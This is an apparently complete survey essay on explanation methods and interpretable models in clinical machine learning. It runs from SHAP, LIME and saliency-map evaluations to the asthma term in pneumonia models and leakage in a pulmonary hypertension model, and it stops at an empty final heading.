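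In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured how unstable explanations were on census data about income. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than SHAP, but SHAP was more sensitive to how the data recorded age. When Patel grouped ages into three, five or ten bands, the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, while 45 to 94% had a large change in SHAP values without a change of class. Some change is legitimate because a grouped age is a different input. The order of the most important features barely changed, so a clinician could rely more on that order than on the exact SHAP values.

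### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a sentence about a different record: had these values been different and everything else the same, the score would have been this instead. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find such records with a search. The software starts from the patient's record x and looks for a record x′ that minimises

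λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the score it is aiming for and d measures how far the new record is from the real one. It raises λ until the model's output is close enough to y′. With a suitable measure of distance, only one or two values change. For a model of diabetes risk with eight inputs, one result was that the woman would have scored 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after the test began had been 154.3.

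Unlike LIME's formula, this statement can be checked exactly by running the model on the altered record. It can also help a doctor look for errors, a use that Wachter and colleagues recommend. If a single creatinine result keeps a patient above the alert threshold, the doctor knows which blood sample to check.

One counterfactual does not show that the other inputs were irrelevant. In the small kidney model, with an alert threshold of 50%, either a normal creatinine or an age under 70 would have cancelled the alert. A doctor who sees only the creatinine counterfactual might conclude that age played no part. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several varied counterfactuals.

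The more serious mistake is to read the sentence as advice on treatment, as a doctor might with the ibuprofen entry in the kidney alert. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians reviewed statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". They rated the statements 4.2 out of 5, and the comment quoted with the score praised them as guidance for counselling patients. But the statements were based only on the model giving a lower score to a record with lower cholesterol. The wording encouraged the misreading. It would have been safer to write "a patient with these results but lower cholesterol would score lower".

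The smallest change to an image that alters a model's output is often too slight for a person to see, so it explains little. Cooke and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a recognisable disease to the X-ray.

### Saliency maps

The simplest saliency map, or heat map, calculates, for every pixel, how much a tiny change in brightness would change the score. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, works on a late layer of the network. This layer contains a set of small grids Aᵏ, each of which records where a certain pattern occurs in the image. For each grid, Grad-CAM averages the gradients of the disease score y over the grid's Z cells:

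αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the grids using these weights and sets negative values to zero: map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ). Finally, it stretches the map over the image.

Grad-CAM shows the clinician an X-ray or scan with a red or yellow patch. The patch's soft edges come from stretching a coarse grid and do not outline a lesion. The map omits evidence against the disease because the method discards negative values. The patch can also be in the wrong place. For *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps from a network that analyzes three-dimensional scans. He judged that 37 marked the correct slice and none marked the core of the lesion.

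Grote points out that even a well-placed patch shows clinicians where to look but not what to see there. A patch over the base of a lung could mean that the network responded to fluid, an infection or a chest drain. It doesn't help a radiologist who finds that area hard to interpret. If the patch covers tissue that looks normal to her, she cannot tell whether the network is responding to a sign that people have missed or to an artefact.

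### Do heat maps reflect the model?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map of what a network has learned should change when the learning is destroyed. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps at each stage. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of those labels, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

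Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when random weights replaced the trained ones, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced the same maps with either set of weights. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. With some other methods, a bird was still recognisable in the map after several layers had been given random weights, so a map can look sensible even when it gives little information about the model.

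In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied the random-weight test to saliency maps for chest X-rays. They also checked whether the maps covered the abnormality and whether separately trained networks gave similar maps. All eight methods failed at least one test. In locating collapsed lungs, the best method scored 0.224, where 1 is perfect, and a network trained to outline the abnormality scored 0.404. Using the same map for every patient, made by averaging all the outlines in the training and validation data, scored 0.142, which was at least as good as most of the methods.

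Guided backpropagation failed the random-weight test in the first study but passed it in the second. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the test. These older studies are a good reason to test a map before using it, but they don't establish which method is best.

Newer tests remove the parts of the image that a map marks and measure how far the network's confidence falls. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared seven methods on a breast MRI model and found that the ranking depends on how the parts are removed. Painting them black creates an image unlike any in the training data, so confidence falls whichever parts are painted. With this approach, the best method scored 0.346 and a random choice of regions scored 0.355, on a scale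 where lower is better. When the researchers instead made the network ignore the regions, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. The model was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking may not carry over to more accurate models. In malignant cases, most of the maps designed to explain a particular diagnosis marked the lesion, yet their scores on the removal test differed considerably.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested whether maps overlapped with the abnormality more than displaced boxes did, whether they matched radiologists' outlines, and whether covering the marked areas changed the model's output. Maps from classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three tests, while those from every medical vision-language model tested (a model that handles both images and text) failed at least one. A hospital would therefore need test results for the particular method and model it plans to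 use.

### When methods disagree

Some disagreement arises because the methods answer different questions. For the patient with both risk factors, the small kidney model gives these numbers, in percentage points:

| Calculation | Age | Creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 20 | 30 |
| LIME, half the weight lost per factor removed | 23 | 33 |
| LIME, nine tenths lost per factor removed | 28 | 38 |
| Fall in risk if only this factor were absent | 30 | 40 |

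All four rows are correct, and here they agree on the order, but with real data the order can differ too. In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the highest correlation between any two of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance was 0.11, which is close to zero. Permutation importance measures how much accuracy is lost across all patients when one input is shuffled, so there was little reason to expect it to match the other two. The paper concludes that reporting only one method gives clinicians a partial picture.

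da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, tested LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and a refined version called Grad-CAM++ on three networks that detect breast cancer in lymph node tissue. Grad-CAM++ agreed best with pathologists' outlines. SHAP did best when da Silva removed the marked pixels and measured the effect on the output. So the map that best matched the pathologists was not the one that best matched the model. A pathologist is likely to prefer the first, although only the second test measures fidelity.

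The maps overlapped only partly, with scores from 0.52 to 0.71, where 0.71 means that two regions of equal size share 71% of their area. The study treats the higher scores as a sign that the methods agree on features that matter, and suggests highlighting regions that at least two methods mark. That would filter out some quirks of single methods, but not a shortcut that the network has learned, which all the methods might correctly mark. The comparison with pathologists also left out every image that the networks had misclassified, which is when a pathologist most needs a warning.

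The study found better-placed maps in more accurate networks, but it tested only three. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found no consistent gain from larger models, so developers cannot assume that stronger models will produce better-placed maps.

Heat maps can also change even when the diagnosis stays the same. *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography* (2026) compressed and reconstructed mammograms. With the better methods, the classifier's accuracy hardly changed, but its heat maps were only moderately similar to those for the original images (0.59 to 0.76, where 1 is identical). *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a finding that adding 10% noise to images reduced the stability of explanations by up to 53%. Clinicians have no principled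 way to choose between two conflicting explanations because there is no correct one to compare them with.

### Are these the model's reasons?

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that regulators should not make explanations added after training a condition for approving medical AI. In their account, an opaque model makes the prediction, and a second algorithm then fits a simple function to the model's predictions without using the patients' outcomes. The match cannot be perfect, because the two functions would then be the same. The explanation is therefore a rationalisation after the fact and need not give the actual reasons for the output.

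They expect other harms besides ersatz understanding. An investigator looking into a mistake may follow the explanation to the wrong cause, especially in a product with several opaque parts. Doctors may combine the explanation with their own beliefs into a convincing story, as they have with treatments that later turned out not to work. A legal requirement for explanations could also rule out the most accurate models in fields such as imaging. Experiments are needed to determine how explanations affect doctors' decisions.

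The account fits LIME well but the other methods less so. SHAP for tree models reproduces the score exactly, and a counterfactual is true of the model, so imperfect imitation cannot be the whole problem. The two kidney models with identical bars support the same conclusion better, because even an exact summary can omit what the doctor wants to know. Babic and colleagues also object that similar patients can get different explanations. This is sometimes correct behaviour, because a tree model's output can jump at a cut-off and a faithful explanation should change with it. That justification does not apply when LIME produces two different lists for the same patient.

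They propose letting users ask for the model's output with different inputs. This is close to the counterfactual method they criticise, because a doctor could use it to make her own counterfactuals. She could enter a normal creatinine, see the score fall to 20%, and learn something true about the model that the SHAP bars did not show.

### Exposing gross shortcuts

Babic and colleagues accept that explanations can help researchers form hypotheses and improve a system, and the evidence for this use is better. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

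In another of their experiments, people without training in machine learning compared two programs that sorted texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. The program that did better on held-back texts (94.0% against 88.6%) did worse on new websites (57.3% against 69.0%), because it relied on clues such as the word "Posting" in message headers. Most participants used the explanations to pick the program that did better on new websites, whereas the test scores alone favoured the other one. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a similar fault in a medical dataset, where the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. This is leakage, meaning information in the training data that gives away the answer and would be missing in real use. An explanation that listed the ID number as the top contribution would make the fault hard to overlook.

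Heat maps did the same for the Covid-19 X-ray networks when they highlighted the letters at the edge of the film. Grote accepts that they are very useful for such glaring cases, but not for understanding how a model works as a whole. A doctor on a ward also has only one patient's map to look at, while developers can look at hundreds of explanations, notice a pattern and test it, as DeGrave and colleagues did by swapping the letters.

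These methods do not reveal some shortcuts. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia photographs as "retro". LIME explains an image by switching patches of it on and off, but no single patch accounts for a tint that covers the whole picture. A heat map could likewise miss the differences in sharpness and contrast in one of the Covid-19 collections, since they may not be confined to one part of the X-ray.

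## Can the model itself be made readable?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build models people can read from the start, because the model's own calculation is then the explanation. Among readable models, point scores and additive models use tables of patient data, such as ages and laboratory results, while concept bottleneck models and prototype networks are mostly for images.

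### Point scores

A point score adds up a few whole numbers and converts the total into a risk. Doctors have written hundreds of them by hand. An invented score for kidney injury might give 2 points for raised creatinine and 1 point each for age over 70, low blood pressure and taking a drug such as ibuprofen, with

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(total − 4))

A patient with all four has 5 points and a risk of 73%. The same patient without the drug would have 4 points and a risk of 50%. A doctor can work this out from a printed card and see what the card leaves out. No row covers recent blood loss, so if her patient has just lost a lot of blood, she knows to raise the estimate herself. Rudin points out that users of an opaque model often cannot tell whether the score already includes a fact like this.

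A computer can choose the points. An algorithm called RiskSLIM looks for the whole numbers b, each between −10 and 10, that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of rows with b ≠ 0)

Here xᵢⱼ is the value of input j for past patient i, and yᵢ is 1 if that patient had the disease and −1 if not. The first part is small when the points fit the n past patients well. The second part adds λ for every row, so a higher λ gives a shorter card. Restricting b to whole numbers makes the search hard, and rounding the weights of an ordinary regression tends to give inaccurate scores. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months adding, dropping and rounding variables by hand before using the algorithm. It can find the best or nearly best score within minutes if there are not too many variables.

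### Additive models

The invented card gives the same point to a patient of 71 and a patient of 95. An additive model replaces each row of the card with a curve:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)) for a risk p, is the sum of a constant, β₀, and the height of a curve, f, for each variable. To check a prediction, a doctor reads the height of each curve at her patient's value and adds the heights to the constant. A popular version, the explainable boosting machine, builds each curve from many small trees that use only that curve's variable.

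Separate curves cannot show that two inputs strengthen each other's effects. In the small kidney model used to illustrate SHAP, a patient with both risk factors has a risk of 60%, but adding the two separate effects on the log-odds scale gives only 49%. Reaching 60% requires a further term of 0.44 that applies only when both factors are present. Developers therefore often include a limited number of these pair terms, each of which a doctor can view as a coloured grid.

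### The asthma term

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes why a mid-1990s project rejected its most accurate models. The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, neural networks reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate model made of readable rules included the surprising rule that asthma lowered the risk of death.

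The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital using such a model to decide on admissions might have sent home the people who most needed that care. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it but could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression.

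Caruana and colleagues then trained an additive model on records of 14,199 patients from the old project. It had 56 terms, ten of them for pairs of variables, and asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original project had not noticed these two effects, which may have the same cause as the asthma effect. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because nobody in the data had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had entered normal and unmeasured rates as zero. A hospital that entered a true rate of 85 would have been using the model in a range where it had no data.

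An example with invented numbers shows how a clinician could repair the asthma term. The constant is −3, the patient's age adds 1.2 and asthma subtracts 0.5. The total is −2.3, which corresponds to a risk of 9.1%. If the clinician removes the asthma term, the total becomes −1.8 and the risk rises to 14.2%.

This edit stops the model from treating asthma as protective, and in this version it changes nobody else's score. But it does not give the correct risk. The patient now gets the same figure as someone of the same age without asthma, while Caruana and colleagues say that people with asthma are at much higher risk if they are not admitted. The clinician could change the term to +0.5, which would give a risk of 21.4%. But so few patients with asthma went without intensive care that the records contain little data for choosing between +0.5 and any other number.

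Other terms may still contain part of the treatment's effect. People with asthma are more likely to wheeze, for example, so if the developer deletes the asthma column and retrains the model, the term for wheezing may take over some of the missing −0.5. The label also still records who died after receiving treatment, whereas a doctor deciding on admission needs to know who would die without it. The usual accuracy test is a poor check on the edit because the held-back patients received the same care, so a safer model may do slightly worse on them.

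In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) built a tool for edits of this kind and used it with a physician on the same pneumonia model. They removed the asthma term, a change they called conservative because the true risk for patients with asthma might be above average. They also raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, which had been similar to that of people 30 years younger. In a model of sepsis in children, a physician flattened a dip in predicted risk between 103 and 104°F (about 39.4 to 40°C), because the model might not flag a sick child with a temperature in that range.

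These edits involve value judgements. The physician accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cases of sepsis, but Wang and colleagues note that the physician might do the opposite for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms are more harmful. The tool shows which patients an edit affects and lets users undo it, but it cannot prevent a bad one. One of the seven data scientists who tried it worried that people could add any relationship they liked.

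### Concept bottleneck models

Curves work for variables that mean something to a doctor, but a single pixel means nothing. A concept bottleneck model therefore makes its prediction in two steps:

findings c = g(image), then diagnosis y = h(c)

People choose the findings, such as "irregular border", and label them in the training images. The first step, g, is an ordinary deep network that gives each finding a score. The second step, h, is usually a simple model, such as a regression, and receives only those scores. A radiologist who disagrees with a score can correct it and see how the diagnosis changes, but she cannot see how the network produced the score.

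The scores can carry more information than their names suggest. Suppose a developer trains both steps together on data in which older patients have more cancers. Training favors any scores that improve the diagnosis, so the network may learn to score an irregular border in breast tissue 0.63 for an older patient and 0.60 for a younger one. The second step can use this difference, but a radiologist would read both scores as "probably irregular". If she corrects the score to 1, she also removes the hidden information about age, and the diagnosis may change for a reason unrelated to the border.

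Developers can reduce the problem by training the first step only on the findings and keeping it unchanged while they train the second. Graded scores may still contain some extra information. Passing on only a yes or no for each finding limits this further, but the model can no longer distinguish a slightly irregular border from a very irregular one.

### Prototype networks and the mammography study

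A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of stored training images, called prototypes. It describes each part with a list of numbers and calculates the squared distance d between the two lists. The similarity is

s = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

where ε is a tiny constant. If ε is 0.0001, an identical part scores 9.2, a part at distance 1 scores 0.69 and a part at distance 10 scores about 0.1. The prediction is a weighted sum of these similarities, and the user sees the matching parts side by side.

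Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, combined this method with named findings to assess breast masses on mammograms. Their network divides the image into 196 patches, compares each patch with 11 prototypes and averages the nine highest similarities for each prototype. From these averages it calculates a score for each of three types of edge: circumscribed (clearly defined), indistinct (blurred) and spiculated (with spikes). The last step converts the three scores into a probability of cancer:

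m = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated

p = 1 / (1 + e^−((m − 155) / 100))

Barnett and colleagues trained this last step after the rest of the network so that the cancer labels could not influence the edge scores. The formula is short enough for a radiologist to challenge. For instance, radiologists usually regard a blurred edge as suspicious, but in this formula it lowers the probability of cancer. There may be a harmless reason, such as the contrast with spiculated masses, but a radiologist can see the discrepancy and ask about it.

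Their first attempt, a plain prototype network, was highly accurate but relied on medically irrelevant parts of the image. A radiologist then marked the relevant parts of each mass's edge on 30 images, and the researchers penalized prototypes during training for responding elsewhere. For images without these detailed marks, they penalized responses outside the mass.

| | AUROC, type of edge | AUROC, cancer | Strongest response inside the area of the mass |
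|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues' network | 0.951 | 0.84 | 94% |
| Plain prototype network | 0.911 | not given | 51% |
| Ordinary deep network | 0.947 | 0.87 | 45% (Grad-CAM) |
| Radiologists | not given | 0.91 | not given |

The paper compares the readable network with an unconstrained one, although Grote wrote that it was unclear how the two compare. The readable network was slightly better at classifying edges and slightly worse at detecting cancer. Both differences are uncertain because the test sets contained only 78 and 75 images, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.84 runs from 0.74 to 0.94. The comparison with radiologists is also rough, because they had more information than the network but worked on consumer-grade monitors and do not normally estimate probabilities. The researchers had also excluded 579 of the original 1,136 images because the edge of the mass was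 obscured, so the results do not apply to about half of the masses they collected.

The 94% mainly shows that the penalty worked, since the model was trained to do this. On a stricter measure, only 41% of the strongest response fell on the part of the edge the radiologist had marked, still more than the 21 to 24% for the other methods.

The displayed match can also mislead. A radiologist may see spikes in both patches and assume that the network matched them for that reason, when it matched them because both were bright or grainy. The network learned where to look from a radiologist's marks, but the marks didn't specify which property to compare. The network's reasons were meant to be the useful part of its output, because doctors recommend a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 2%, so predictions of 5% and 95% lead to the same decision. Barnett and colleagues left it to future reader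 studies to test whether the network helps radiologists. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) reports that other researchers have since applied prototype networks to brain scans, for instance to classify tumours.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

A common view is that making a model readable makes it less accurate. Nasarian, Alizadehsani and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Interpretable ML System to Enhance Trust in Healthcare*, write that readable models may be slightly less accurate, but also that some authors see no scientific evidence for a general trade-off. Rudin calls the idea that the trade-off is necessary a myth. She notes that a well-known chart of the trade-off, from an American defence research programme, had no data behind it and no units on its axes.

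Her main claim is that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on tables of meaningful variables. She also argues that comparisons on a fixed dataset miss the main benefit of readable models, which is that people can find and correct faults in the data, then train again. In her work on electrical failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while reading the models and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.

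Rudin also offers a reason to expect accurate readable models in many fields. When data are limited, many different models often predict almost equally well. She calls this group the Rashomon set. If it is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read, though Rudin accepts that finding it can be computationally hard. But if many models with different variables predict equally well, a doctor who reads one of them learns how that model works but much less about what causes the disease.

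Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin on tabular data, if the readable model is flexible enough. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), Krishnamoorthy tested several methods on 40 datasets, 16 of them artificial. A compact readable model had a mean AUROC within 0.014 of tuned boosted trees, and explainable boosting machines did slightly better than the compact model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) cites an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the trade-off between accuracy and readability. In *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025), a neural network designed to show the effect of each variable performed about as well as its opaque counterpart.

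Simpler models can lose much more performance. *XNNTab* (2025) compared methods on seven datasets using the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1. Logistic regression came within 0.04 of the best opaque model on three datasets but fell far behind on the others, scoring 0.476 against 0.942 on one of them. A neural network designed to be readable scored 0.878 on that dataset and stayed within about 0.02 of boosted trees on the other six.

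On the medical data that Caruana and colleagues used, the additive model was the most accurate in their table at predicting death and almost level with boosted trees at predicting readmission:

| Model | AUROC, death from pneumonia | AUROC, readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many trees averaged) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
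| Additive model with pair terms | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The table omits the neural networks from the 1990s. Their AUROC had been about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on the same pneumonia data, so they were probably about as accurate as the additive model. Logistic regression was also at a disadvantage because experts had grouped its age and other measurements into bands. When the additive model used the same bands, its AUROC fell by about 0.01.

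Readable models may be limited more by their length than by their accuracy. Explainable boosting machines store much larger tables of values than Krishnamoorthy's compact model, which needed 14 to 28 times fewer components than the boosted trees. Methods that keep a model short often discard variables that predict little on their own, so they can miss, for example, two blood markers that are informative only in combination. Krishnamoorthy's method looks for such pairs, but it did worse on datasets where three or more variables had to be combined.

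Readable models are harder to build for images. Grote distinguishes strong interpretability, found in simple models such as regressions and decision trees, from moderate interpretability, found in deep networks with some readable parts. He doubts that a simple model could replace a deep network that performs extremely well on a clinical task, and sees more promise in moderate interpretability. One example is BagNets, which classify an image by adding up evidence from small patches and performed almost as well as the best networks on a large collection of everyday photographs.

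Grote adds that some of the apparent advantage of opaque models may come from overfitting to popular test sets, and that he would prefer a model with stable performance to one that is usually excellent but sometimes fails badly. That preference is sensible, but a readable model is not necessarily stable or safe. A readable pneumonia model with the asthma term could pass a test at any hospital that sends patients with asthma to intensive care, so someone would still have to read the term and recognise the danger.

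### How much can a doctor actually read?

A model in a readable form can still be too long to read. Rudin cites the finding that people can handle only about five to nine items at once. The additive model for readmission had 4,456 terms, so Caruana and colleagues showed only the six that raised each patient's risk the most. One patient had a predicted risk of 93%, compared with an average of about 9%. On the log-odds scale, that is a difference of about 5, of which the six terms explain only 1.5. The terms are true parts of the calculation, but a doctor who reads only these six gets a summary, much like the bars of a SHAP chart.

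The top four terms for this patient were also closely related: the number of hospital stays ever, in the last 12 months, in the last 6 months and in the last 3 months. Together they tripled the odds of readmission. If a clinician thought the model relied too heavily on past stays and deleted one of these terms, most of the effect would remain. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) similarly describes additive models as readable only if they are simple enough, and as harder to interpret when they distinguish between several diagnoses.

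Grote questions whether there is a clear line between built-in and added explanations. Barnett and colleagues' network highlights regions of the image, as Grad-CAM does, and Grote asks whether building the highlighting into the last layers, instead of adding it on top of them, affects how faithful the explanation is.

The prediction of Barnett and colleagues' network depends on its similarity scores, so changing a score can change the prediction, whereas deleting a Grad-CAM map does not affect the prediction. But the network is readable only from the prototypes onwards. The layers that turn the mammogram into numbers are as opaque as those of any other deep network, and a fault in them would affect every similarity score. Describing the network simply as interpretable hides this limit.

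Grote also doubts that the approach would work where medical knowledge is less advanced. Radiologists already had names for the edges of breast masses and could mark them on an image. For a disease whose signs nobody has yet described, experts would have no named findings to mark.

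## What do clinicians learn by helping to build a model?

Experts can name few early signs of idiopathic pulmonary arterial hypertension. Pressure rises in the lung arteries for no known reason, and without treatment the heart fails and median survival is under three years. The first symptoms are breathlessness and fatigue, which doctors often attribute to more common diseases such as asthma, so the right diagnosis typically takes about two years. A British team tried to find these patients earlier by training a model on their hospital visits, and clinicians took part throughout.

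### Three people and one algorithm

Winter and Carusi studied the project at a referral centre in a National Health Service teaching hospital. Between May and October 2019 they interviewed three people working on the algorithm: a clinician, a data scientist and a biomedical scientist. They also observed the weekly meetings where specialists decide on diagnoses and treatment. They used the meetings to learn about the disease and plan their questions, but their account of how the team built the model comes from the interviews. They acknowledge that three interviews limit how far the findings generalise.

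They do not name the centre, but the model is very probably the one from Sheffield described in Kiely, Doyle and colleagues (2019), *Utilising artificial intelligence to determine patients at risk of a rare disease*. The details closely match, including the software and the national records used to build it. If so, the team submitted its results a week after the interviews began, and the participants were mostly recalling finished work. The interviewers also had some connection to the Sheffield team. Kiely and another senior member later co-wrote a commentary with them on the value of collaboration, Carusi, Winter and colleagues (2023), *Medical artificial intelligence is as much social as it is technological*.

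Winter and Carusi ask how clinicians come to accept a model as an "epistemic operator", meaning anything that makes a difference to what people know or can know. Heart scans already have this status in hospitals, but a new algorithm has yet to gain it. To answer the question, they borrow the term "operational logics" from research on digital games, where it refers to a level between the program code and what appears on the screen. A player who has learned that touching a ghost means losing a life knows something about how the game works without having read any code. Players learn this from a finished game, but Winter and Carusi argue that clinicians can learn the equivalent while a model is still being built.

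### Where the labels came from

The team first had to decide which past patients had the disease. English hospitals record diagnoses with ICD-10, an international list of codes. The list has no specific code for this disease, as Bergemann, Allsopp and colleagues (2018) point out in *High levels of healthcare utilization prior to diagnosis*, an earlier study from the Sheffield project. Staff often use the code for "primary pulmonary hypertension", an older name, but they also use that code for related conditions. In national records from 2009 to 2014, 127,815 adults had some code for pulmonary hypertension. The researchers kept those who had been to a specialist centre and had the pressure in their heart measured with a catheter, and removed those with codes for other forms, which left 589 probable cases.

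The developers therefore took their labels from the referral centre, where a team of physicians and radiologists reviews each patient's tests and agrees on a diagnosis. They linked these patients to their national records. With a colleague's help, the clinician also spent a long time checking how other doctors had used the codes, and recorded whether the colleague agreed. The biomedical scientist accepted that coding elsewhere depended on local habits, but thought people who knew this could use the data.

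Through this work, the clinician learned that a "case" in the model meant a patient whom specialists at this centre had examined thoroughly. A doctor who sees only a risk score would not know that. But Winter and Carusi report that "bias" in the team's discussions nearly always meant diagnostic error and rarely social or racial bias. They concede that the team arguably should have considered both. People who never reach a specialist centre cannot appear among the cases, so a model trained this way may be worse at finding patients whom doctors are slow to refer.

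### Familiar software and unexplained questions

The data scientist chose XGBoost, a popular package for building boosted trees. Winter and Carusi think that using a well-known package gave the collaborators common ground and made the outputs easier to interpret. This is the weakest part of their case, because knowing how XGBoost trains a model doesn't tell someone what a particular model has learned. The Sheffield model averages 100 sets of 50 trees, and 5,000 trees are too many for anyone to read, even someone who knows the package well.

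The clinician's knowledge of the disease had more influence on the inputs. Staff from the bioinformatics company asked the clinician which features of a patient's history suggest the disease, which count against it and which other illnesses resemble it. They did not explain why, and the clinician guessed that they wanted to avoid biasing the system. The clinician called the arrangement "a bit of a half-way house", because a computer alone might miss something important and doctors alone might exclude something that nobody had recognised as important.

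Kiely and colleagues describe a similar compromise. A computer listed the diagnosis and procedure codes that appeared in at least 1% of the cases, along with codes that were rare in cases but more common in other patients. Two clinical experts then independently picked the relevant ones without seeing how frequent each code was, and a code stayed if either expert chose it. With age added, this gave 141 variables. Hiding the frequencies was sensible because it made the experts rely on their medical knowledge instead of approving whatever correlated with the disease. But it meant that they helped choose the inputs without learning how strongly any of them would affect a score.

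### The model that was too good

During training, the data scientist got a result that looked far too accurate for a difficult problem. "If it's very good that's usually an alarm bell," the data scientist told the interviewers. The developers, who were visiting the hospital every two or three weeks, asked the clinician and the biomedical scientist to go through the outputs. The developers did not tell them the accuracy figure, because a realistic model would then have disappointed them.

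The clinician could explain what had happened. Patients with this disease collect various codes over the years, some of them wrong. Often, somebody enters the code for primary pulmonary hypertension just before the patient is referred to the specialist centre. A model that receives this code will be very good at identifying the disease, but this is leakage, because the model is supposed to find patients who don't have the code yet.

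Some invented figures show how large the effect can be. Suppose that 80% of patients with the disease have the code in their records, that no other patients do, and that a model uses nothing else. In a random pair of one patient with the disease and one without, the first scores higher 80% of the time. In the other 20% of pairs the scores are equal, and a tie counts as half:

AUROC = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90

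If every record ends before the code appears, all the pairs are ties and the AUROC is 0.50. If the records are cut slightly too late and 30% of the patients with the disease still have the code, the AUROC is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. This modest figure would alarm nobody, although it comes entirely from leakage.

The collaborators therefore had to agree on two dates for each patient. The index date is when the model makes its prediction, and the look-back date is where its data begin. An index date on the day before diagnosis would make the task easy, but the clinician would already suspect the disease and be waiting for a final test. An index date many years earlier would leave the model with almost nothing to detect. In the Sheffield model, the index date is the last relevant hospital event before the patient's first visit to the specialist centre, and the data go back up to five years before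 that event.

That rule might not have been enough. A patient might see a cardiologist in March, get the code at a second cardiology appointment in April and first visit the specialist centre in June. The April appointment would be the last relevant event, so the code could still be in the data. Kiely and colleagues also removed the code entirely, along with the code for other secondary pulmonary hypertension, because both could artificially inflate the results.

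The data scientist also worried that a model could succeed too easily by separating very ill people from healthy ones, without learning anything specific to the disease. The Sheffield team therefore compared its cases only with patients who had a diagnosis relevant to the disease, which reduced the comparison group from 11.4 million people to about 3 million.

Many published models have the same fault. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, 2025) trained models to predict death in hospital from the diagnostic codes for that stay alone, which staff finalise only after the patient has left. The models had AUROCs of about 0.97, and codes such as brain death and palliative care were among the strongest predictors. Of 92 published models that predicted events during a hospital stay from the same public data source, 37 used these codes. Chiavegatto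 Filho, Batista and dos Santos (*Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, 2021) objected to leakage in an XGBoost model for predicting high blood pressure.

Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to decide in advance when the model will make its prediction, and to ask clinicians whether each input would be known by then. However, the documentation of the data they studied already warned against using the codes in this way, so developers could have avoided the error by reading it carefully, without a clinician's help. The clinician's contribution to the pulmonary hypertension model was harder to replace. The data scientist had the model's code, the data and the accuracy figure, and could tell that something was wrong, but explaining it required knowing when doctors enter a particular code in the process of referring a patient. Neither the data scientist nor the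 clinician had known beforehand that this would matter.

### How well the Sheffield model performed

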